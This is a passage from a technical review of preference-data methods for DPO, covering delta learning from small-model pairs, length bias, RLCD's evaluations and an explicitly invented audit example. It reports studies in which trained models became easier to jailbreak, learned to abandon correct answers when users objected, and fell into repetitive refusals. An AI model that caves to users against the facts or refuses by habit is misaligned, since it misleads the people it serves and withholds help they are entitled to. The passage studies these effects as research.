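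Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs and found no single difference common to all of them. On mathematics and coding prompts, Qwen 3B sometimes gave the right answer where Qwen 1.5B gave a wrong one. On factual questions, it sometimes gave more detail, and on questions with a short answer, it sometimes showed its reasoning. Some differences were probably cruder. The 1.5B model's chosen responses averaged 777 tokens (words or parts of words), while the 0.5B model's rejected ones averaged 1,318, perhaps because such a small model sometimes repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. A student trained on such pairs could learn to avoid repeating itself without learning much about what makes an answer good.

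Labeling the larger model's response as the better one is reliable only when both models come from the same family. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that Gemma 2 2B clearly outperforms Qwen1.5 4B with half as many parameters.

### How large the gap has to be

To find out how much the gap matters, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each possible pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the gap as the difference between two models' average scores. The student's results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fits the same curve. Its gap and that of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs are both beyond the point where results level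 off, which helps explain why the two datasets worked equally well.

Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B helped less than the gap between chosen and rejected responses would suggest, presumably because this model is much weaker than the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Replacing the 3B model's chosen responses with better ones from larger models added little. DPO with the 3B model's chosen responses improved the student more than training it to imitate the 72B model's responses, but the student had already trained on strong models' answers, which may have left less to gain from imitation.

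Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse than before training, and the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in their log-probabilities. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2 and that of the rejected response by 8, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.44. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, since training then makes good responses less likely. That explanation is incomplete, because the 32B and 14B models are both strong, yet pairing them didn't push the student below its starting score.

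### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a simple model that answers yes-or-no questions. The student is a list of $d$ weights, $\theta_0$, and it answers yes to an input $x$ when $\theta_0 \cdot x \geq 0$. The correct answers come from unknown weights $\theta^*$. If the inputs follow a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, the student's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the correct ones. With $\alpha_0$ as the cosine of that angle,

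$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha_0}{\pi}$$

There are also two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, with cosines $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. For simplicity, let all the weight vectors have length one. Suppose $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and $\alpha_r = 0.3$. The student is then about 80% accurate, and both teachers are worse, at about 67% and 60%.

For each input, the better teacher gives the chosen answer $y_c$ and the worse teacher the rejected answer $y_r$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training raises $\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)$. If $p$ is the student's probability of answering yes, the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ is $(y - p)\,x$. Subtracting the gradient for the rejected answer from that for the chosen one removes $p$:

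$$(y_c - p)\,x - (y_r - p)\,x = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The student therefore learns only from inputs where the teachers disagree. The average update over all inputs points in the direction $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, toward the better teacher and away from the worse one.

Training thus moves the student from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ grows with the amount of training. At the start, the student's cosine with the correct weights changes at the rate

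$$v \cdot \theta^* - \alpha_0\,(\theta_0 \cdot v)$$

The first term equals $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. For the second, one can split the student and $v$ into a part along $\theta^*$ and a part at right angles to it, which represents errors. The parts along $\theta^*$ contribute $\alpha_0(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)$ to $\theta_0 \cdot v$, and the errors contribute an overlap $s$. Substituting both gives

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s$$

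The student improves at first if $\kappa$ is positive. In the example, the first part of $\kappa$ is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. With an overlap of 0.05, $\kappa$ is 0.072 − 0.040 = +0.032 and training helps, but with an overlap of 0.10, it is 0.072 − 0.080 = −0.008 and training hurts. The first part depends on the teachers' accuracies only through their difference, so two poor teachers can be as useful as two good ones.

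The overlap compares the student's errors with the difference between the teachers' errors. In many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. If the errors in the example are random, the overlap exceeds the critical value of 0.09 about 12% of the time in 100 dimensions, but only about 0.01% of the time in 1,000 dimensions. Geng and colleagues use this to show that most pairs of teachers with a gap will improve the student if there are enough dimensions.

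A positive $\kappa$ doesn't guarantee a large improvement. If the teachers' errors in the example are unrelated to each other and to the student's, stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and training for much longer lowers it toward 55%. But if the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, most of them cancel out in $v$, and the student's accuracy can rise from about 80% to about 88%. Two models from the same family probably share many errors, which may be one reason why pairing them works.

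Language models are more complicated than this, and their errors aren't random. The models learn from much of the same text, so a student may well share more errors with one teacher than with the other.

### The case for better chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than the gap. They scored responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model and sorted them into five levels of quality. Before training, the student's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7. When the chosen response was always the best one, the final score ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5, depending on the rejected response. When the rejected response was always the worst one, better chosen responses raised the final score from 25.8 to 36.5.

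In those comparisons, the gap changes along with the quality of the chosen responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Their theory points the same way. They show that the model that minimises the DPO loss is

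$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_r$ cancel out, and the trained model simply reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to do much better than that.

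But the formula allows it, because common values of $\beta$ are well below 1 and the exponent then magnifies any difference. If a response is 1.5 times as likely among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies its probability by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, before rescaling. So the model can go well beyond the chosen responses, as it did with the bold headings. Real training usually stops long before it reaches this optimum.

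The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues also found that a wider gap stops helping after a certain point, and the gaps in Pan and colleagues' datasets may all have been beyond it. This is hard to check because the two groups measured gaps on different scales. They also used different benchmarks. Pan and colleagues' largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, while improving the chosen responses added only 0.7 to 3.1 points on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K. A gain of 8 points on one benchmark raises an average of 11 benchmarks by only 0.7, so it could easily go unnoticed in Geng and colleagues' averages. For a developer who mainly wants a pleasant chatbot, a small model's chosen responses may therefore be a greater limitation than those averages suggest.

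The rejected response may also matter more than Pan and colleagues found. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that choosing a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average reward for its prompt is critical. Choosing one this way requires many responses to each prompt and a strong reward model, which the size rule was meant to make unnecessary.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each of three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with large, medium and small score differences. The results got worse as the gap narrowed, which they attribute to the effect Geng and colleagues saw with the 72B model, where both responses become less likely. But the model improved when they first trained it on the clearer pairs with DPO and then trained it to imitate the chosen responses from the close ones.

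This remedy probably wouldn't work for pairs from small models. UltraFeedback contains many responses from strong models such as GPT-4, which are worth imitating. When Geng and colleagues removed these responses from the dataset, imitation made their student models worse. A developer who has only weak responses therefore depends more on a clear gap between them than a developer who has strong ones.

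### How open recipes use small models

Two open recipes have since paired a large model with a very small one. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a later family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the developers gained nothing from updating their older preference data with responses from better models. They then designed pairs with a clear gap between the chosen and rejected responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones for 125,000 pairs. Another 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Olmo 3* reports that the two kinds of pairs improved different abilities and worked best together.

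The recipe for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, seems to be similar. BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a third-party summary of Hugging Face's guide, also lists Qwen3-32B for the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. It mentions scoring by an external reward model too, so model size may not have been the only basis for the preference labels. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on its pairs with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO that gives more control over whether the probability of each response rises or falls. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), introduced the method.

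In both recipes, the small model writes only the rejected responses. The chosen ones come from a model more than 50 times as large, which is also much larger than Olmo 3's 7B version or SmolLM3. The recipes are good evidence that a very small model can supply useful rejected responses. These responses take little compute to generate, and the model doesn't have to be prompted to write badly. But the recipes don't test whether a small model can also supply the chosen responses, and Geng and colleagues' experiments remain the main evidence that it can.

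### What else the gap teaches

Two models differ in more than quality, and the student can learn those other differences too. Geng and colleagues tested their models on six safety benchmarks, three for refusing unsafe requests and three for resisting jailbreaks. Refusals hardly changed, but the average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 before training, by an amount that depended on the training data.

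| Preference data | Resistance of the chosen model | Resistance of the rejected model | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 79.1 |

The pairs that gave the best overall results did the most damage here. Geng and colleagues suggest that the gap pointed in the wrong direction because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. That explanation doesn't fit the Llama results, where the student still lost eight points even though Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B. Part of the loss may come from the prompts, which all four datasets share and which may not bring out useful differences in safety.

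Blank and colleagues found a clearer case in Olmo 3's 7B model. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after. The pairs contained almost nothing that could have taught this directly. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

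But of the two models that wrote the response pairs, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on their pairs raised the student's rate to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues also trained students on data from 15 pairs of models from three families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Imitating the chosen responses had less than half the effect of DPO, so most of the increase came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. A developer could read thousands of these pairs without noticing the problem, because it appears only as a slight difference across the whole dataset.

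Curci and colleagues argue that such differences can also stop the student from learning what it should. As with opposite prompts, the student can pick up any habit that separates chosen from rejected responses, and here the same two models write every pair. Suppose a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. The best guess from that feature alone is then correct with probability

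$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses lists in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 40%, guessing from lists alone which response came from the larger model is right 65% of the time, and more data from the same two models won't change this. In the logistic-regression example, such a habit corresponds to an error that the two teachers don't share, so it doesn't cancel out.

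These habits can be easy to detect. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B. Responses from OLMo 2 models barely differed in length, but Curci and colleagues could still often tell two of the models apart on GSM8K from formatting alone, such as bold text and hash signs. For another pair of models, formatting separated the responses perfectly.

They then tested whether this affects training. They took the prompts from OLMo 2 1B's preference dataset, which was built with many models and an LLM judge, and had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B write new responses. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the new pairs of responses. Three got worse, and the other three stayed about the same or gained far less than they did from the original data. OLMo 2 1B itself gained 4.8 points on four benchmarks with the original data and lost 0.1 on average with data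 from single pairs of models. During training, the models learned to rank the single-pair data much more accurately than the original data, which suggests that they had found a shortcut.

This is hard to reconcile with the success of Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B on Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT. But Curci and colleagues didn't repeat either of those experiments, and they used different students, prompts and generating models, so their results don't refute that success. Their Qwen3 pairs also favoured longer responses, while Geng and colleagues' chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Results are still likely to depend heavily on which two models write the pairs.

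Using more models partly solves this problem. Curci and colleagues ranked nine models by their benchmark scores, divided them into three tiers, and drew each pair of responses from two different tiers. A model in the middle tier could write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another, so its habits were a less useful clue to which response was chosen. Compared with using a single pair of models, this raised the average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B. Qwen1.5 4B gained slightly, and Mistral-7B didn't benefit on average. The method needs benchmark scores to rank the models but no judge, and its gains were still well below those from the judged data.

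## How the quality of the pairs is judged

A model can learn a set of pairs very well and still get worse on benchmarks, as half of the student models did in Curci and colleagues' experiment. Measuring the pairs therefore can't replace measuring the model trained on them, and both kinds of measurement miss some problems.

### Measures of the pairs

Label accuracy is the most obvious measure, but the judge is often another model. A LLaMA-7B trained on Anthropic's human preference data judged RLCD's labels, and Yang and colleagues warn that Anthropic's annotators may have used a different definition of harmlessness. Label accuracy also weights every error equally, although Tao and Li found that mislabeling two nearly equal responses does little damage.

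Another measure is how well a preference model can tell chosen from rejected responses in pairs it hasn't trained on. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this for RLCD's 40,000 helpfulness pairs. A preference model based on LLaMA-7B ranked 80% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for StackExchange answers ranked by votes and 61.5% for the human-labelled answers in WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. The 80% only means that chosen and rejected replies differ in some consistent way. Length is part of that difference, since always picking the longer reply gives the right answer for 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. Gap scores like those Geng and colleagues got from GPT-4o have a similar weakness, because they measure how much two responses differ but not in what way.

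To measure variety, Yang and colleagues took 10,000 words from many replies, using at most the first 20 words of each, and calculated the share of distinct words. The harmlessness pairs written by LLaMA-7B were about equally varied under the two methods, with a share of 21.5% for RLCD and 21.3% for RLAIF. After training on these pairs, however, the RLAIF model's replies had a share of 25.9%, while those of the RLCD model, which gave repetitive refusals, had only 11.0%. The variety of the pairs gave no indication of this difference. The measure may also exaggerate the repetition, since a model that opens every refusal in the same way may give different reasons after the first 20 words.

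Yang and colleagues measured fluency only in the finished models' replies. They used perplexity, a score that falls as text becomes easier for a language model, in this case GPT-3, to predict. The RLCD model's harmlessness replies scored 2.23, the RLAIF model's 2.33, and those of LLaMA-7B without further training 2.41. A lower score usually suggests more fluent text, but repeated refusals are also easy to predict. The RLCD model's repeated refusals, which made its replies less varied, may therefore have improved its fluency score.

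### Measures of the trained model

Human comparison comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it is expensive and often hasty. RLCD's annotators were told they could go with their initial reaction. Quick judgements are reasonable for tone, but they will miss many factual errors, such as the claim that Edison invented the video camera. With 200 comparisons per matchup, an even split has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

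GPT-4's 1,000 comparisons reduce the margin of error to about 3 points but don't correct any bias in its judgement. The table shows how often GPT-4 and the annotators preferred the same output when RLCD was compared with each alternative. It leaves out pairs on which GPT-4 gave no clear preference, which were most common when it judged helpfulness in offensive conversations.

| Data and opponent | Harmlessness prompts, harmlessness (%) | Harmlessness prompts, helpfulness (%) | Helpfulness prompts (%) | Story outlines (%) |
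|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained LLaMA-7B | 71.4 | 63.4 | 86.5 | 75.9 |
| 7B, RLAIF | 76.1 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| 7B, context distillation | 70.7 | 64.6 | 79.6 | 72.3 |
| 30B, untrained LLaMA-7B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 69.7 |
| 30B, RLAIF | 75.4 | 64.5 | 62.8 | 59.0 |
| 30B, context distillation | 75.1 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 69.1 |

The highest figures are less impressive than they look, because two judges will often agree by chance when one model wins most of the time. If GPT-4 prefers RLCD in a share $g$ of pairs and the annotators in a share $h$, unrelated choices would still agree in a share

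$$gh + (1-g)(1-h)$$

On helpfulness with 7B data, GPT-4 preferred RLCD to untrained LLaMA-7B in 90.7% of comparisons. If the human annotators did so in 88%, they would agree with GPT-4 81% of the time by chance, so the 86.5% agreement in the table is only slightly better than chance. The 75.4% agreement on harmlessness against RLAIF with 30B data is much stronger evidence that GPT-4 judges as people do, because GPT-4 chose RLCD in only 60.3% of those comparisons and chance agreement would be close to 50%. By the same reasoning, the 59.0% agreement on outlines is poor.

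A held-out reward model is cheaper than people and gives the same score every time. On harmlessness with 7B data, the reward model trained on human preferences gave the RLCD model an average of 1.43, the RLAIF model 1.11, the context distillation model 0.80 and untrained LLaMA-7B 0.26. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, RLCD's 0.32 lead over RLAIF corresponds to a 58% chance of winning, far below its 84.8% win rate with GPT-4 as the judge. Some of that gap is expected, because the reward model predicts what one crowdworker would choose, and crowdworkers are inconsistent enough to keep its probabilities near 50%. The reward model will also have learned any bias the crowdworkers shared.

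Benchmarks with checkable answers don't depend on a judge's taste, but they miss effects they don't test for. Geng and colleagues' best data raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks by more than 6 points while also making it much easier to jailbreak.

### The length criticism

Singhal and colleagues argue that much of the effect of reinforcement learning from preferences is to make output longer. They tested this on WebGPT, StackExchange and RLCD's helpfulness pairs. They trained a preference model on the RLCD pairs, then used its scores as the reward for further training a LLaMA-7B model that had already received supervised training. The average reply grew from 59 to 94 tokens, and the average reward rose by 0.94.

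To find out how much of the gain was due to length, they sorted replies from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group:

$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b w_b\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in group $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of replies in that group. Suppose that after training, the average reward rises from 4.0 to 4.2 for short replies and from 5.0 to 5.2 for long ones. If long replies also go from 20% to 80% of the total, the overall average rises from 4.2 to 5.0. Only 0.2 of that 0.8 gain, or 25%, comes from better replies of the same length.

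With the RLCD pairs, 27.2% of the gain remained at equal length, compared with 53.4% for StackExchange and 2.0% for WebGPT. People labelled the WebGPT answers, so losing most of the gain at equal length isn't limited to pairs written by a small model.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the preference model with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{120} - 1\right|$$

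The reward based only on token count is highest at 120 tokens and falls steadily on either side. The model trained with it won 64% of comparisons with the starting model, and the model trained on the learned reward won 63%. With 500 test prompts, that difference is too small to show that either model is better, so this judge's comparisons showed no measurable benefit from the 40,000 preference pairs beyond that of counting tokens.

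The judge was a set of simulated annotators that ran on OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues note that it may favour length. It didn't reward length alone, though. When they sampled eight replies from the starting model and kept the longest, the replies averaged 117 tokens but won only 52% of comparisons. Training on the length reward without the penalty for drift produced replies that averaged 163 tokens and won 51%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the model has to add content to get longer. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the length reward improved more than length. These results don't rule out a bias towards length, because the longest of eight random replies may well be rambling, and its faults could cancel out the judge's preference for length.

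Later work gives more reason to suspect such judges. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes length bias in model judges as well documented, even for GPT models, and therefore also reports win rates statistically corrected for length. GPT-4o's labels made Geng and colleagues' student model wordier, which also suggests a length bias. Zhao and colleagues found that reward models' scores rise steeply with length among short responses and then level off. RLCD's replies are short, so they may fall in the range where length has the most influence.

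Balancing the pairs by length does not always remove the length bias. Singhal and colleagues discarded RLCD pairs until the chosen and rejected replies were longer equally often and by the same amount, but the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The same treatment reduced it to slightly below zero on WebGPT and StackExchange. The preference model may have learned to reward detail, which longer replies usually contain more of, so some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate. It may also have learned some worthless habit that happens to go with length, and the correlation does not distinguish between these explanations.

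Reducing the correlation didn't guarantee a better assistant either. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which the worse reply belonged to a different prompt, which trained the preference model to assess relevance. The correlation dropped to 0.43 and accuracy stayed at 80%, but the resulting assistant wrote even longer replies, averaging 112 tokens, and lost to the standard version by 56 to 44. DPO on the original pairs lengthened replies only from 59 to 68 tokens, so the problem may be smaller in the later studies that use DPO.

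### Length in RLCD's own results

Yang and colleagues' only limit on length is a maximum of 300 tokens. They point out that longer replies are often more helpful and longer outlines are often better, which is true up to a point. The table compares the average length of the two models' outputs with GPT-4's verdicts.

| Data and task | RLCD (tokens) | RLAIF (tokens) | RLCD's length relative to RLAIF's | GPT-4's preference for RLCD (%) |
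|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, harmlessness | 66.5 | 42.1 | 1.6 | 84.8 |
| 7B, helpfulness | 118.0 | 35.4 | 3.3 | 85.4 |
| 7B, outlines | 115.9 | 54.8 | 2.1 | 78.5 |
| 30B, harmlessness | 73.3 | 78.1 | 0.9 | 60.3 |
| 30B, helpfulness | 108.3 | 84.7 | 1.3 | 47.8 |
| 30B, outlines | 138.7 | 88.6 | 1.6 | 35.9 |

GPT-4 didn't just pick the longer output. With 30B data, RLCD's outlines were more than 50% longer than RLAIF's, but GPT-4 preferred them only 35.9% of the time. With 7B data, RLCD did about equally well on harmlessness and helpfulness, although its length advantage was much greater on helpfulness.

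Within each task, however, RLCD's relative length and win rate both fell when the data came from the 30B model. RLAIF's helpfulness replies grew from 35 to 85 tokens, and RLCD's lead on helpfulness disappeared. Data from the larger model probably trained RLAIF to give fuller answers, which would make its replies both longer and better. Comparing only replies of similar length could separate length from quality, but Yang and colleagues didn't do this.

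### Contrasts that fall on style

The responses in a pair can also differ in wording, which is harder to measure than length. In June 2026, *RLCSD* reported how adding a worked solution to the prompt changes a model's predictions on mathematics problems. The log-probability of mathematical words and symbols, such as numbers and operators, changed by 0.083 on average. The change was about three times as large, at 0.263, for paragraph breaks and style words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". Training on the difference between predictions with and without the solution tended to shorten the model's reasoning.

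That result comes from comparing a prompt that contains a solution with one that doesn't. The imbalance was much smaller when a correct solution was compared with an incorrect one in the same template. Switching to that comparison raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 74.8 to 78.4 on mathematics and from 61.5 to 68.2 on logic puzzles. RLCD's prompts also share a template, which should help, but the two cases are only loosely similar. Descriptions such as "a very kind person" are meant to change the tone of a reply, and harmlessness has no equivalent of the correct answer to a math problem.

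*RLCSD* also reports a case in which the model that was slightly better at mathematics was the worse teacher. A base model with 1.7 billion parameters learned mathematics from one of two 4-billion-parameter teachers. The instruction-tuned teacher had an average score of 34.9 and the other had 32.5, but the instruction-tuned teacher's student reached 15.7 and the other's reached 20.7. The instruction-tuned teacher differed from its student most on words such as "The", "If" and "Thus", while the other differed most on digits and symbols. This training used the teachers' word probabilities instead of preference pairs, but two models that write pairs can also differ more in style than in substance.

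### Weak labels and large wins

On harmlessness, only 54% of RLCD's labels on LLaMA-7B's pairs were correct, yet the model trained on them beat the RLAIF model in 84.8% of GPT-4's comparisons. RLAIF was easy to beat because its own labels were worse than chance. But the RLCD model also beat the original LLaMA-7B in 82.8% of comparisons, so RLAIF's weakness isn't the main reason for RLCD's high win rate.

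A preference model can become much more accurate than its training labels if the errors average out. Among 40,000 labels that are 54% correct, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 3,200. If the labels were random, the difference would typically be about 200, so the model has plenty to learn from. Even so, RLCD's preference model was right on only 52.4% of the human-labelled test pairs. It may have been more accurate on the LLaMA-7B replies it scored during reinforcement learning, but nobody collected human labels for those.

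The preference model may instead have learned a single habit that usually pays off, such as refusing. Suppose one reply in a pair is a refusal and the other isn't in 10% of pairs, and the label is right for 90% of these pairs and random for the rest. Overall accuracy is then

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.54$$

A model trained on labels like these learns almost nothing except to refuse. But the test conversations were often provocative, so a model that refuses much more often would win most of them. The repetitive refusals from the model trained on 7B data fit this explanation. Fixed wording can't be the whole reason for the wins, though. The model trained on 30B data won 78.9% of comparisons with untrained LLaMA-7B, and its replies were nearly as varied (21.3% distinct words, compared with 22.9%).

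GPT-4 may also have favored refusals too much. It was asked which reply was more "socially acceptable, ethical, or inoffensive", and a refusal is rarely offensive. But the annotators were asked the same question and also preferred RLCD, both to RLAIF and, by 5.44 to 3.56, to untrained LLaMA-7B, so a bias in GPT-4 can't by itself explain RLCD's wins, though it probably inflated them. GPT-4 also clearly preferred RLCD to context distillation, while the annotators rated the two nearly equal. RLCD's replies in that comparison averaged 66.5 tokens and context distillation's 26.5, so length may have influenced GPT-4's ratings.

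The held-out reward scores suggest another reason, which has little to do with correct labels. RLCD raised LLaMA-7B's score by 1.17, but RLAIF also raised it by 0.85, even though its preference model usually preferred the more harmful reply. Much of the gain may come from something both methods do, such as stopping a base model from rambling. Untrained LLaMA-7B's replies averaged 67.5 tokens, about the same as RLCD's, but their standard deviation was 89.1, compared with 28.8 for RLCD. A few very long replies probably raised the untrained model's average above the length of its typical reply.

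So the evidence rules out GPT-4's bias as the sole cause, and it counts against the preference model having learned to judge harm accurately in general. It doesn't show whether that model judged LLaMA-7B's replies well or mainly recognised refusals. To find out, people could label several hundred new pairs of LLaMA-7B replies. If the preference model is accurate only when exactly one of the two replies is a refusal, it has mainly learned to recognise refusals.

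The length criticism doesn't settle this either, because Singhal and colleagues used only RLCD's helpfulness pairs. In a small test with Anthropic's human labels for harmlessness, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, and training didn't make replies longer. They suggest that short replies, including refusals, are often harmless.

### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has made 1,000 helpfulness pairs with a small base model and opposite prompts. A modest audit could combine human judgement with two short training runs. The results below are invented. The 95% margins use the usual formula for a share $p$ of $n$ cases:

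$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Check | Invented result | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human sample | People agree with 136 of 200 labels (68%) | ±6.5 |
| Length-matched accuracy | People agree with 87 of 150 labels (58%) | ±7.9 |
| Most common opening, chosen replies | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | ±1.8 |
| Same opening, rejected replies | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | ±0.9 |
| Model trained on the labels | Wins 310 of 500 against the starting model (62%) | ±4.3 |
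| Model trained on reversed labels | Wins 205 of 500 against the starting model (41%) | ±4.3 |

For the blind sample, the developer draws 200 pairs at random, removes the prompts' descriptions and shuffles the order of the replies. Two people should judge each pair, because how often they agree with each other is a rough upper limit on how often the labels can match either of them. With 200 pairs, a result of 68% is clearly better than chance, but the sample is far too small to detect labels as weak as RLCD's on harmlessness. Even if people judged all 1,000 pairs, a true accuracy of 54% would be distinguishable from 50% only about seven times in ten.

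The length-matched check uses pairs in which the longer reply exceeds the shorter by no more than 10%. If 150 pairs qualify and the measured accuracy is 58%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 66%. The drop from 68% could also be due to chance, since its margin is about 10 points. Halving the 8-point margin on the matched pairs would take 600 of them, and the developer would have to generate about 4,000 pairs to find those. Even a real drop wouldn't prove that the labels only track length, because replies of similar length may also be closer in quality.

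Zhao and colleagues use a related check that needs no matching: they report a reward model's accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. The chosen response was longer in 58% of their data, so a model that always picked the longer one would get 58% overall, with 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

In the variety check, guessing from the common opening alone would identify the chosen reply 53.5% of the time. This clue is weak, but training can amplify it, so the developer should count the same opening again in the trained model's replies. The share of distinct words is also worth measuring, always on the same number of words, because it falls as a sample gets larger. No simple formula gives its margin of error, but the developer can estimate it by resampling the replies with replacement 1,000 times and measuring how much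 the share varies.

For the reversed-label control, the developer runs DPO twice from the same starting model, swapping the chosen and rejected replies in the second run. A judge then compares each trained model's replies to 500 prompts with the starting model's, ideally seeing every pair in both orders. The two win rates differ by 21 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the direction of the labels matters. If both models had won 60% of their comparisons, the improvement would have come from an effect of training that doesn't depend on which reply is labeled as chosen.

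Reversing the labels also reverses any preference for length, so this control can't separate helpfulness from wordiness. A third run that always marks the longer reply as chosen would help. If that model also wins about 62% of the time, the developer has no evidence that the original model learned anything from the pairs beyond a preference for length. All of these margins of error account only for the choice of test prompts. Two training runs on identical data can turn out differently by chance, so each run needs a few repetitions before a difference of several points means much.

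## What the results show about knowledge in base models

Yang and colleagues gave base LLaMA-7B, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, descriptions of kind and unkind replies and had it write replies to match. Those written from the kind descriptions were still better on average, so predicting text must have taught the model which replies fit which descriptions. This is the argument for latent knowledge, which a model doesn't show by default but a prompt can bring out.

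Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. If a kind and an unkind description are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ followed the kind one is

$$P(\text{kind} \mid x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x,\text{kind})}{\pi(y \mid x,\text{kind}) + \pi(y \mid x,\text{unkind})}$$

A reply that is three times as likely after the kind description therefore gets 75%. A model that writes differently under the two descriptions contains enough information to tell the replies apart, and DLMA's probability score extracts it in a similar way. But software outside the model has to do the calculation. Training on text doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answer when asked which reply is better, and on harmlessness LLaMA-7B's answers were worse than chance.

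LLaMA-7B might have written the better replies by copying the manner of AI assistants whose conversations were in its pretraining text. Or it might have followed surface cues, such as writing swear words after "toxic" and apologies after "harmless", without having learned much about what hurts people. In studies of other models, the ability to write better replies might have come from training after pretraining. A model that relied on copying or surface cues would still have learned to do so in pretraining, but there would be less reason to expect it to behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

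### Which models can test the argument

A base model wrote RLCD's pairs, so later training can't explain them. But the Qwen and Llama models in the delta learning experiments were instruction-tuned, so the larger ones may have written better responses because they learned more from their instruction data, not because they learned more in pretraining.

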